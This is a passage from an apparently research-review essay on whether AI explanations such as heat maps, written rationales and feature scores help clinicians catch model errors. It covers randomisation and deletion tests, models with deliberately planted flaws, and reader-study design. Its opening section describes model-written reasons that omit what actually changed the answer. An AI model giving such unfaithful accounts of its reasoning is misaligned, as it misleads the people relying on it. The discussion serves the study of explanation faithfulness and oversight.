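Lack and colleagues cite studies in which chain of thought did not always reflect how the model reached its answer. They conclude that developers should discourage asking models for reasons to show to users. Their paper argues this without a new experiment, and evidence that chain of thought is not always faithful is weak support for a general ban. A written rationale may still help a doctor check a diagnosis, although she cannot treat it as evidence of how the model works. If the rationale cites a raised white cell count, she can look up the count and judge whether it supports the diagnosis, whether or not the count played any part in the model's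 answer.

A researcher can test whether a model's written reasons are faithful by changing the input and checking whether the reasons mention the change. Suppose a model reads a patient's notes twice, and the second copy adds that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia. If the answer changes to pneumonia but the reasons mention only the cough and the blood count, they omit what changed the answer. The researcher can also alter a step in the reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same however the step is altered, it probably did not depend on that step.

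### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also intervene, but on components inside the model, such as neurons and layers. For the X-ray model, a researcher would record the network's internal activity on thousands of images and look for a component that responds to a feature such as the hospital tag. She would then switch that component off and run the model again. If the output falls from 0.87 to 0.30, the component mattered for this output. If the output doesn't change, either the component was active but irrelevant, or another component did the same job.

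This gives better evidence of what the model uses than a heat map does, but only for one component at a time, and Afroogh and colleagues warn that the full account may be complex. They also want researchers to present such findings as facts about the model, not about the world. A component that responds to haze in the lung does not show that haze indicates pneumonia, so medical applications need a radiologist to say what the pattern is and whether it should count as evidence. This process takes too long for a doctor with 30 seconds, though a developer with several months could do it.

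### Randomising the model

The simplest test of a heat map is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the map changes, as it should if it depends on the model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on trained image networks by replacing the learned weights with random values, layer by layer, starting from the output.

Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network. Maps from guided backpropagation and from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed the same however much of the network was randomised. With integrated gradients, the ranking of positive and negative points lost all relation to the original almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible, and a person could easily have taken the map for a good one.

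In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data, so the network could only memorise them. It reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. They also compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model, and found them strikingly similar.

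*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, using images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The result of a randomisation test therefore depends on the images, and one failure does not prove that a method is useless everywhere. Passing doesn't prove much either, because a map can change when the model changes and still highlight the wrong region.

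### Deleting inputs

If a heat map correctly marks the evidence the model used, removing the marked regions should change the output a lot, and keeping only those regions should preserve the output. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* applies the second test to chest X-rays. The test starts from a degraded image, restores the highest-ranked points first and tracks how quickly the model's score recovers. A higher test result means a faster recovery.

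| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.735 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.711 |
| Points chosen at random | 0.683 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.639 |
| XRAI | 0.610 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.493 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.491 |

Five of the seven methods did worse than chance, including Grad-CAM, even though it passed the randomisation test. The researchers advise caution about the measure, partly because the low-scoring methods gave maps that looked more focused. That is a poor reason to doubt the measure, since the randomisation tests showed that a map's appearance can be misleading.

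A better reason is that a half-restored X-ray is unlike anything the model has seen in training, so the model's score may change because the image is strange. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that results from such tests vary with how the researcher removes the inputs, and that different versions of a test can disagree about the same explanation. One remedy is to retrain the model on the altered images, but then the researcher is testing a different model.

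### Planting a known flaw

To test whether an explanation would reveal the kind of fault that harms patients, researchers need a model with a fault they already know about. Randomising and deleting cannot show this. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such models for *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of every child in the "pre-puberty" group, so that a network learning to estimate bone age could rely on the tag. Other models learned from a striped pattern or a blurred background, and the researchers repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

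They confirmed each flaw by adding the tag, stripe or blur to clean images from other groups. They counted a model as flawed if its prediction switched to the linked group for more than 85% of those images, and as sound if it switched for fewer than 10%.

They then scored the heat maps for visual similarity, where 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and 0.2 to 0.4 is weak. The ideal map for a flawed model colours only the tag. On tagged hand X-rays, three of the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.67 against this ideal, and guided backpropagation scored 0.81. Heat maps can reveal a visible flaw when the image contains it. All four methods performed poorly on the blur.

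The methods also gave false alarms. When a sound model, which did not rely on the tag, received a tagged hand X-ray, its heat map still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal. The colour on the edge of the film that gave our doctor a reason for doubt may therefore not be evidence of a fault in the model.

A developer who does not suspect the tag might look only at X-rays without one. For those X-rays, the maps from flawed and sound models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her to the flaw. On their scale 0.35 is weak similarity, so the flaw did change the maps somewhat, but a developer normally has no sound copy of her model to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure the gap between flawed and sound models, and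 argues that some explanations may reveal unknown flaws.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without a warning about possible flaws, people who saw only the flawed model's predictions gave it a median of 4, while those who also saw heat maps, concept scores or influential training images gave it a median of 3. After a warning, only the group with concept scores rejected the model, with a median of 2, and the heat-map group's median was still 3.

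### Comparing heat maps with expert markings

The remaining test is popular in medicine because it is easy to understand. Radiologists outline the diseased area on an X-ray, and researchers measure how well the heat map matches the outline. *MedicalPatchNet* uses two common measures. The hit rate is the share of images in which the map's strongest point falls inside the outline. Intersection over union is the area that the map and the outline share, divided by the total area that they cover. If the map covers 40 squares, the outline covers 50 and they share 30, together they cover 60 squares and the score is 30/60, or 0.5.

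In 2022 Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues compared how well seven heat-map methods and human experts located 10 conditions on chest X-rays, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reports that all seven methods did worse than radiologists. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, quotes the team's conclusion that heat maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

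That conclusion is fair for a doctor who takes the coloured area to be the diseased area. But the comparison is an ambiguous test of faithfulness, because a poor match may mean either that the map misrepresents the model or that the model used something other than the disease. For the COVID-19 model that responded to patients' shoulders, a faithful heat map would score zero, while a false one that coloured the lungs would score well. A researcher can distinguish the two causes of a poor match by covering the coloured region and running the model again.

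### What developers can do with explanations

Developers may already be the main users of explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey which found that organisations often used them only internally, for troubleshooting. Rudin describes a well-known success of this kind, in which researchers noticed that their network for chest X-rays was responding to the word "portable" printed on the image. The word indicates the type of X-ray machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs.

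Based on their planted-flaw experiments, Adebayo and colleagues advise developers looking for such faults to start with a suspicion, choose images that contain the suspected signal, and compute the explanation for the diagnosis linked to it. But a developer who already suspects the tag can test it without a heat map. She can paste the tag onto 1,000 clean X-rays and count how many diagnoses change, as the researchers did to confirm that their models were flawed. A heat map helps her only if it reveals a problem she had not thought of, and the heat maps in the 2022 experiments were weakest at revealing such problems.

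Sonna and Grastien's method allows a more exact audit of models that use tabular data. For patients with a symptom that clinicians treat as decisive, they check whether the model could reach the same diagnosis without using that symptom. If it could, the diagnosis may be right for a reason that a clinician would dispute. They apply the method to data on breast cancer, heart disease and mental health. Someone has to specify the decisive symptoms or check candidates drawn from the training data.

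Developers can also use explanations to compare models. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes three networks that read the same lung CT scans. The networks' predictions had a correlation above 0.99, but their LIME heat maps had a correlation below 0.26. The researchers conclude that the networks relied on different parts of the image. If so, agreement among the three would be poor evidence that any of them will work in another hospital.

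But the study used only LIME, whose maps depend partly on which patches it happens to switch off. The low correlation could therefore come from LIME rather than from differences between the networks. Running LIME twice on the same network would show how much its maps vary between runs. Covering each network's highlighted regions would show whether its diagnosis depended on them.

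## Measuring whether users catch model errors

Doctors who see a heat map may accept as many of the model's mistakes as doctors who don't, even if the heat map passes every test of faithfulness. Only an experiment with users can show whether the heat map helps them catch more mistakes.

### From a faithful explanation to a user who understands it

Baer and colleagues tested an intermediate step, whether people understand a model better when its explanations are more faithful, or "correct" in the paper's terms. They showed 200 graduates, recruited online, curves that were each overlaid with a heat map. A simulated AI sorted every curve into one of two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys of similar size hid that stretch, so participants needed the heat map to find it. The map marked the right stretch for one group. For the other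 three, the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped the right stretch by only 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

Participants with fully faithful maps predicted 69.0% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would have given 50%. The drop from full faithfulness to 70% was clear, but lowering the overlap further to 55% made no meaningful difference. The result for 85% was inconclusive. With fully faithful maps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55%, nobody predicted more than 15.

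In this task, a badly unfaithful explanation was useless, and even a perfectly faithful one helped fewer than half of the participants who saw it to predict the AI's output well. A new method that gains a few points on a faithfulness score may therefore make no difference to users. But the experiment had no group without a heat map, and its participants, unlike doctors, had no knowledge of the subject. The simulated AI was also never wrong, so the experiment could not test whether participants would catch its errors. A doctor who can predict that the X-ray model will output "pneumonia" still has to work out whether the patient has it.

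### A procedure for a sound test

Researchers usually measure whether users catch model errors with a reader study, in which professionals judge the same set of cases with different kinds of assistance. Each kind of assistance is called an arm of the study.

1. Collect several hundred old X-rays from patients whose later tests established whether they had pneumonia. Run the model on all of them and sort its outputs into right and wrong.
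2. Choose cases so that a known share of the outputs is wrong, preferably the share the hospital expects in practice. Publish that share.
3. Recruit ward doctors, since they are the people who will use the tool.
4. Assign them at random to three arms: no AI, the model's output alone, and the output with its explanation. Keep the images, patient records and time limit the same in all three.
5. Record each doctor's final decision, and her own first reading if the hospital plans to ask for one.
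6. Report the catch rate and the wrongful override rate separately for each arm, with their margins of error. Name the main outcome before the study starts.

The difference between the second and third arms is the effect of the explanation. The no-AI arm has no catch rate, because its doctors see no output to reject, but it shows how doctors do unaided on the cases the model gets wrong. If they would diagnose 70 of those 100 patients correctly unaided and only 40 after seeing the model's output, the output leads to 30 more misdiagnoses. An explanation that raises the number of correct diagnoses to 50 prevents 10 of those 30.

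*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) used these three arms with eight professionals who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. The participants did their normal job on real recordings, each covering about twelve hours of data. Because there were so few participants, the study is a better model for a trial's design than for its size.

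Recording a person's answer before they see the AI's shows where the errors come from. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when the two answers differ: the person keeps a correct answer, gives up a correct answer, adopts the AI's correct answer, or keeps a wrong one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also defines reliance only when the answers differ, because when they match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

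The catch rate also counts errors that the doctor and the model share, so it can be low even among people who resist bad advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten sets of decisions, including some by dermatologists. People kept a correct answer 80% of the time when the AI contradicted it, but switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one only 34% of the time. An explanation might therefore do more good by persuading doctors to accept valid corrections than by helping them resist bad ones, and researchers could not distinguish these effects without recording doctors' first readings.

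However, asking clinicians for their own assessment before they see the AI's recommendation can change their decision. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies of clinicians, describes one in which participants did better when they saw the recommendation first. A trial should use the same order as the hospital will.

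### When accuracy rises and the catch rate falls

A group of doctors can become more accurate overall while catching fewer of a model's errors. Suppose a model is correct on 900 of 1,000 cases. Without explanations, doctors follow 90% of its correct outputs and catch 40% of its incorrect ones. With explanations, they follow 96% and catch 25%.

| | Output alone | Output with explanation |
|---|---|---|
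| Right outputs followed (of 900) | 810 | 864 |
| Right outputs wrongly overridden (of 900) | 90 | 36 |
| Wrong outputs caught (of 100) | 40 | 25 |
| Wrong outputs missed (of 100) | 60 | 75 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 850 | 889 |

Accuracy alone would show an improvement from 85.0% to 88.9%, even though the doctors now miss 15 more of the model's mistakes. Accepting every output without checking it would give 90% accuracy, higher than either group's.

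In signal detection terms, the question is whether the doctors' discrimination between right and wrong outputs, *d*′, has improved:

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(wrongful override rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Without explanations, *z*(40%) is −0.25 and *z*(10%) is −1.28, so *d*′ is 1.03. With explanations, *z*(25%) is −0.67 and *z*(4%) is −1.75, so *d*′ is 1.08 and discrimination has barely changed.

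The change is in the threshold, which is the amount of suspicion a doctor needs before she rejects an output. It is calculated as minus the average of the two *z* values, and it rises from 0.77 to 1.21. If the doctors had become this much more willing to accept outputs, with no gain in discrimination, they would have caught about 23.5% of the errors at the new override rate. The remaining 1.5 percentage points are the explanation's contribution to spotting errors. A hospital might get most of the rise in accuracy by telling its doctors that the model is right nine times out of ten.

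Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed this view of human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and Berger and colleagues adapted it to AI advice. Berger and colleagues count following right advice as a "hit", whereas the calculation above counts rejecting wrong advice as one. Both conventions give the same *d*′ for the same data, but the sign of the threshold flips, so readers comparing papers have to check which convention each one uses.

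The explanation in the example adds 15 missed errors and prevents 54 wrongful overrides. It therefore reduces total harm only if a missed error is less than 54 ÷ 15 = 3.6 times as harmful as a wrongful override.

For pneumonia, a single cost ratio may be too crude, because either kind of mistake can leave a sick patient untreated or give a healthy one antibiotics. It is better to report the catch rate separately for each direction of error. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* does this for an AI that disagreed with the reference diagnosis in 12% of cases. When the AI missed an abnormal finding, readers followed it 70% of the time, a catch rate of 30%. The study's headline accuracy, which rose from 68.9% to 90.0% with AI, does not show how often readers failed to catch these errors.

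The example also assumes that a doctor who rejects a wrong output then gives the right answer. This must be true when the only answers are yes and no. But if the model chooses among ten diagnoses, a doctor can reject a wrong one and replace it with another wrong one. A study of such a model should count how many rejections led to the correct diagnosis.

### The same pattern in a real experiment

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found something similar with 240 people who had bought or assessed used cars. They judged whether the prices in 16 online listings were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw the model's written reasons.

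When people were shown reasons for the advice, they followed right advice more often (74.6% against 69.9%). They overrode wrong advice slightly less often (37.7% against 40.0%), but that difference could easily be chance. Their decisions improved overall, but they could hardly tell right advice from wrong with or without reasons (*d*′ calculated from these rates is 0.35 with reasons and 0.27 without). Accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9% across the four versions of the interface, so every group did worse than the model would have done by itself.

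The researchers also tried showing separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. People then followed right advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%), and *d*′ stayed at about 0.3. They took agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the advice was sound, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement did not indicate whether it was. This made the test demanding, because agreement might well be informative in a real system, and the same display might then help.

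### How many clinicians a trial needs

Wrong outputs are rare, so the catch rate determines the size of a trial. Suppose a funder wants to detect a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 50%, with an 80% chance of finding it if it exists and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of judgments of wrong outputs needed in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

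This number of judgments would be enough if each came from a different person. But judgments by the same clinician are correlated, because some clinicians are more sceptical than others, so each extra judgment from one clinician adds less information. If each clinician judges *m* wrong outputs and the correlation between a clinician's judgments is ρ, the required total is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten wrong outputs per clinician and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the trial needs about 730 judgments, or 73 clinicians, per arm. A three-arm trial needs 219 clinicians, and if the model is wrong 10% of the time, each must read 100 cases to see ten errors.

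| Change in catch rate to detect | Judgments per arm before correction | Clinicians per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 75% (the target in the ward doctor's requirement) | 149 | 29 |
| 40% to 50% | 384 | 73 |
| 40% to 45% | 1,529 | 291 |

Giving each clinician more cases has a limited benefit. Doubling the wrong outputs to 20 each reduces the number of clinicians needed per arm from 73 to 56, and no number of cases would bring it below 39. The assumed correlation of 0.1 is a guess until someone runs a pilot. If it were 0.2, the trial would need 108 clinicians per arm with 10 wrong outputs each.

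A more efficient design has every clinician work both with and without the explanation, so that differences between sceptical and trusting clinicians cancel out. By the same calculation, a study would then need about 35 clinicians in total, each judging ten wrong outputs in each condition, to detect the rise from 40% to 50%. This assumes that the explanation helps everyone about equally and that clinicians carry nothing over from one condition to the other. The second assumption is doubtful if the explanations have taught them how the model tends to fail.

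The cases should vary too, and it is better to draw each clinician's ten wrong outputs from a larger pool. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, differences between car listings accounted for a great deal of the variation in accuracy, while differences between participants accounted for almost none. If all 73 clinicians judge the same ten wrong outputs, the results may reveal little about the model's errors beyond those ten X-rays.

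Few existing studies are this large. The median study in Jackson and colleagues' review had 86 participants, and the review excluded studies with fewer than 30. A study that split 86 clinicians into two arms and showed each clinician ten wrong outputs could reliably detect only a change of about 13 percentage points in the catch rate, assuming the same correlation. If such a study finds no effect, it may still have missed a useful improvement.

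### How often researchers test explanations with people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7%) had tested their explanations with people. They gathered the papers with a librarian's help, read the 253 whose titles or abstracts had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", and excluded 16 as off topic. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that she had expected 40%, or 30% at her most pessimistic.

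The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. The search terms for human testing included "user test", "user trial" and "user interview" but not "user study", probably the most common name for such an experiment. In *Position*, which argues for better user studies, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainability papers that included one. Suh and colleagues themselves cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which had evaluated with users. Kraft and colleagues estimate that about 20% of evaluations involve people and about 5% involve real users doing real tasks.

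The last figure matters most to a funder. Even on the more generous counts, most explanation methods are published without anyone checking whether they help their intended users.

Many of the tests that do exist are weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Suh and colleagues also found leading questions, such as a yes-or-no question about whether participants thought a method was explainable. Other studies asked people to choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one with grammatical errors.

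### Common faults in the design

Of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, 11 measured clinicians' trust, 13 separated their results by whether the AI was right or wrong, and only two reported agreement with wrong advice as a measure of overreliance. Asking users whether they understand an AI is no more reliable than asking whether they trust it. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 37% of the people with the least faithful explanation maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole predicted its answers barely better than chance. Participants' ratings tracked their performance only when the maps were fully faithful. Users' opinions were therefore least informative when the explanation was bad, which is when a funder would most need to know about a problem.

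Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Such participants are a reasonable choice for a study of used cars, or for ruling out explanations that nobody can follow. Their results are much weaker evidence about doctors, who can check a highlighted area against a blood test and years of practice. Doctors may therefore catch errors that lay people cannot see, or dismiss explanations that lay people find convincing.

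**Unrealistic error rates.** Changing the model's error rate can reverse a study's conclusion even if users behave the same way. In the invented example, explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 850 to 889 when the model is wrong 10% of the time. With the same catch and override rates but a 30% error rate, users make 750 correct decisions without explanations and 747 with them. At 50%, the figures are 650 and 605, so explanations appear harmful. Readers need both the catch and override rates, not just the accuracy, to redo this calculation for the error rate in their own hospital.

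The sum is approximate because people's behaviour changes with how often they meet a problem. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, radiologists missed more breast cancers when researchers mixed the cases into ordinary screening, where about 1% of patients had cancer, than when they read the same cases in a test with many cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that radiologists without AI flagged 59% of the examinations in a test set with many cancers, whereas radiologists had flagged 34% of the same examinations in the original screening.

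Both studies concern rare cancers, but rare model errors probably have a similar effect. Doctors who find the model wrong in half of cases will start looking for mistakes, so they will catch a larger share than they would on the ward. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, came closer to ordinary conditions by making 12 of 90 AI results wrong, and reported how many were false alarms and how many were missed findings. However, with six radiologists, the study had only 72 judgments of wrong outputs per condition.

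In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict bicycle rentals with the help of a deliberately flawed model, which made large errors in half of the practice cases. Participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. Both groups had explanatory charts and differed only in whether a chatbot or a written guide helped them read the charts, which suits the researchers' question about chatbots. The study can't show that the explanations caused the improvement, because no group saw the model's output alone. People who know that bicycles are less popular in high winds might have corrected the model without any charts.

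Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies also lack placebo explanations, which look like real ones but contain no information about the model. For the X-ray model, a placebo could be a heat map computed for a different patient. One of the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed used a random heat map as a placebo. If doctors also accept more outputs with the placebo, they are responding to seeing a coloured picture, not to information about the model. A placebo arm would add another 73 clinicians to the trial above, so it makes most sense where earlier results suggest that explanations increase acceptance.

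## Clinical experiments with heat maps, feature scores and example cases

In one of the largest clinical experiments with explanations, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians in 13 American states descriptions and X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were in almost the same position as the doctor with the chest X-ray. They judged whether each patient's respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

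### Heat maps of a biased model

The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each clinician worked through nine cases, six of which came with an AI prediction. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model.

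One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of old age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, so a clinician who understood the maps could see the flaw. Real models can learn similar shortcuts. If hospitals underdiagnose heart failure in women, for example, a model trained on the hospitals' records may treat women as low-risk.

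Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73%. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* and Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, report the changes from that baseline.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from no AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
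| Biased model, heat map | about −9 points |

Compared with showing each model's output alone, adding the heat map gained 1.5 points with the standard model and 2.3 points with the biased model. The 2.3-point gain offset about a fifth of the loss caused by the biased model and was not statistically significant.

The heat maps correctly showed that the model was using irrelevant parts of the image, so unfaithful maps cannot explain this result. The unrealistic number of biased outputs doesn't explain it either, since it should have made the clinicians more suspicious. But three such cases may be too few to learn from, and a doctor who used the same model for a month might notice that the maps never highlighted the lungs.

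The experiment's main outcome was the share of all diagnostic assessments that were correct, not the catch rate. A biased model can still be right about a particular patient, since some 80-year-olds do have pneumonia. The experiment is still strong evidence against relying on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model that their clinicians are using for the first time.

### More agreement with right and wrong outputs

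Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a skin cancer model that diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two of the signs dermatologists already use. To explain its diagnosis, it names each sign and outlines it on the image. The researchers asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first without AI, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation.

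Average accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the model's diagnosis, and 73.2% with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The model clearly helped, but the 0.9-point gain from adding the explanation could easily be due to chance. Clinicians' trust in the model and their confidence in their own diagnoses both rose significantly when they saw explanations.

This experiment measured the catch rate, but Chanda and colleagues reported it as agreement with wrong diagnoses. Agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, so the catch rate fell from 37.0% to 32.1%. The confidence interval for the change in agreement runs from −1.2 to +10.9 percentage points, so the explanation may have raised the catch rate by about 1 point or lowered it by almost 11.

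A rough calculation suggests that the explanation did not help clinicians tell the model's right diagnoses from its wrong ones. The model was wrong on about 19% of its test images. If its error rate was the same in the experiment, the reported agreement rates imply that clinicians overrode about 20% of right diagnoses without the explanation and 18% with it. Their *d*′, a measure of how well they distinguished right diagnoses from wrong ones, would then be about 0.5 both with and without the explanation.

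*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler explanation, arrows pointing to the relevant part of a chest X-ray. The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in it. Each diagnosed eight patients with the help of written advice, and half of the cases had arrows. Some participants were told that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a human radiologist.

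The arrows improved the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66% and the radiologists' by 3.41%, though the radiologists' gain was not significant. But all the advice was correct, so a doctor's accuracy was the rate at which she agreed with it. Arrows that made doctors accept any advice, right or wrong, would also have raised accuracy. Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice because they wanted to test an ideal case, and because one or two mistakes among eight patients might have led participants to dismiss the adviser. The experiment shows that the arrows made non-radiologists less likely to reject correct advice, but it could not measure how often doctors catch incorrect advice.

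In a 2024 experiment that Kraft and colleagues cite, 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each read eight chest X-rays with advice that was wrong in two cases. One group saw boxes drawn around the abnormal area, which the researchers called local explanations. The other saw a typical image of the proposed diagnosis beside the patient's X-ray. The researchers called these images global explanations, although each was an example case chosen for one diagnosis.

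When the advice was right, doctors who saw boxes diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly, compared with 85.3% for those who saw example images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The last two figures are close to catch rates, but they exclude doctors who rejected the advice and then chose another wrong diagnosis. Doctors who saw boxes also came to agree with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the advice alone, so it cannot show whether either explanation was better than none.

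The share of doctors who recovered from wrong advice varied more between patients than between explanations. About 53% reached the right diagnosis when the advice was congestion but the patient had pneumonia, while only 14% did when the advice was a lump in the lung but the patient had a broken rib. A trial with more errors of one kind would have produced quite a different recovery rate.

In both X-ray experiments, radiologists prepared the explanatory arrows and boxes by hand. The experiments therefore show how doctors respond to clear, medically sensible marks, which many developers of heat maps hope to produce. They did not test whether an actual explanation method can mark an image that well.

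### Results in favour of explanations

The melanoma group later found a significant gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images with an improved version of the model. Average accuracy was 79.9% when the dermatologists saw only the model's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation, a gain of about half an image out of 16 per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

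All the dermatologists first saw the model's diagnosis without explanations, then saw the same images again with explanations. Some of the gain may therefore come from taking a second look. A comparison group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown whether it did. The earlier melanoma experiment also presented the explanation last, so practice may have inflated the explanation's apparent benefit there too.

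The eye-tracking data show that dermatologists looked more closely when they disagreed with the model. With explanations, their eyes settled on an average of 16.7 points when they agreed and 22.7 when they disagreed. The gap was similar without explanations (14.2 and 19.6), so disagreement itself seems to prompt the closer look. Disagreements fell from 109 to 95 of 753 decisions when explanations were added. Those totals do not separate correct diagnoses from incorrect ones, so they do not show how often dermatologists caught the model's errors.

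The most encouraging result comes from Julian Senoner and colleagues. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* describes their study, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the model's output alone. They also became better at telling the model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones, which is the evidence a funder interested in catching errors needs.

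This result and the one from the biased models may both be right. Radiologists can check a coloured spot against their own reading of the image, and a lesion has a definite location. Respiratory failure often has diffuse causes, and most hospital doctors are not radiologists. Heat maps may therefore help specialists catch ordinary errors in locating a lesion without helping generalists recognise a biased model. These two experiments do not show which of the differences matters.

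The timing of assistance may also matter. In the sleep study by Kraft and colleagues, the eight professionals used either an opaque or a transparent version of the model, either from the start or to check scoring they had already finished. Their median performance on individual events was about 30% better when they used the transparent version as a later check than with opaque assistance. Using it this way also took longer, and most participants preferred help from the start. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

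The researchers had set the model to miss as few events as possible, so the professionals' task was largely to catch its errors by removing false events. The main performance measure, the F2 score, combines missed and false events in one number and gives more weight to missed ones, so it doesn't measure what share of the model's errors the professionals caught. The transparent version also displayed the model's confidence and its decision threshold, which the professionals could have used to find doubtful events without looking at the feature attributions.

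### Correct and shuffled explanations

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested feature scores on a treatment decision, how much insulin to give. Their method scores pairs of inputs as well as single ones. In the earlier example of fever and low blood oxygen, it would give a separate score to the 16 extra points added when both signs are present.

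Eight clinicians set doses for 40 cases without AI, then with the model's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between phases. The average difference between their doses and those chosen by an expert panel fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The improvement from no AI to the full system was significant, but the improvement from adding the explanation alone was not. The clinicians' average confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then to 8.49.

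For ten cases, the researchers also shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so that each score was attached to the wrong input. Experts confirmed that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense. The benefit of AI assistance shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for the four junior clinicians.

This suggests that clinicians do take in what an explanation contains, since otherwise shuffled explanations would work as well as intact ones. It doesn't show that they can use explanations to catch a wrong dose. The researchers altered only the explanations, not the recommended doses, so a clinician put off by a nonsensical explanation might reject good advice. Their measure of benefit also combines accuracy with confidence, so some of the decline may be justified doubt about an explanation that made no sense.

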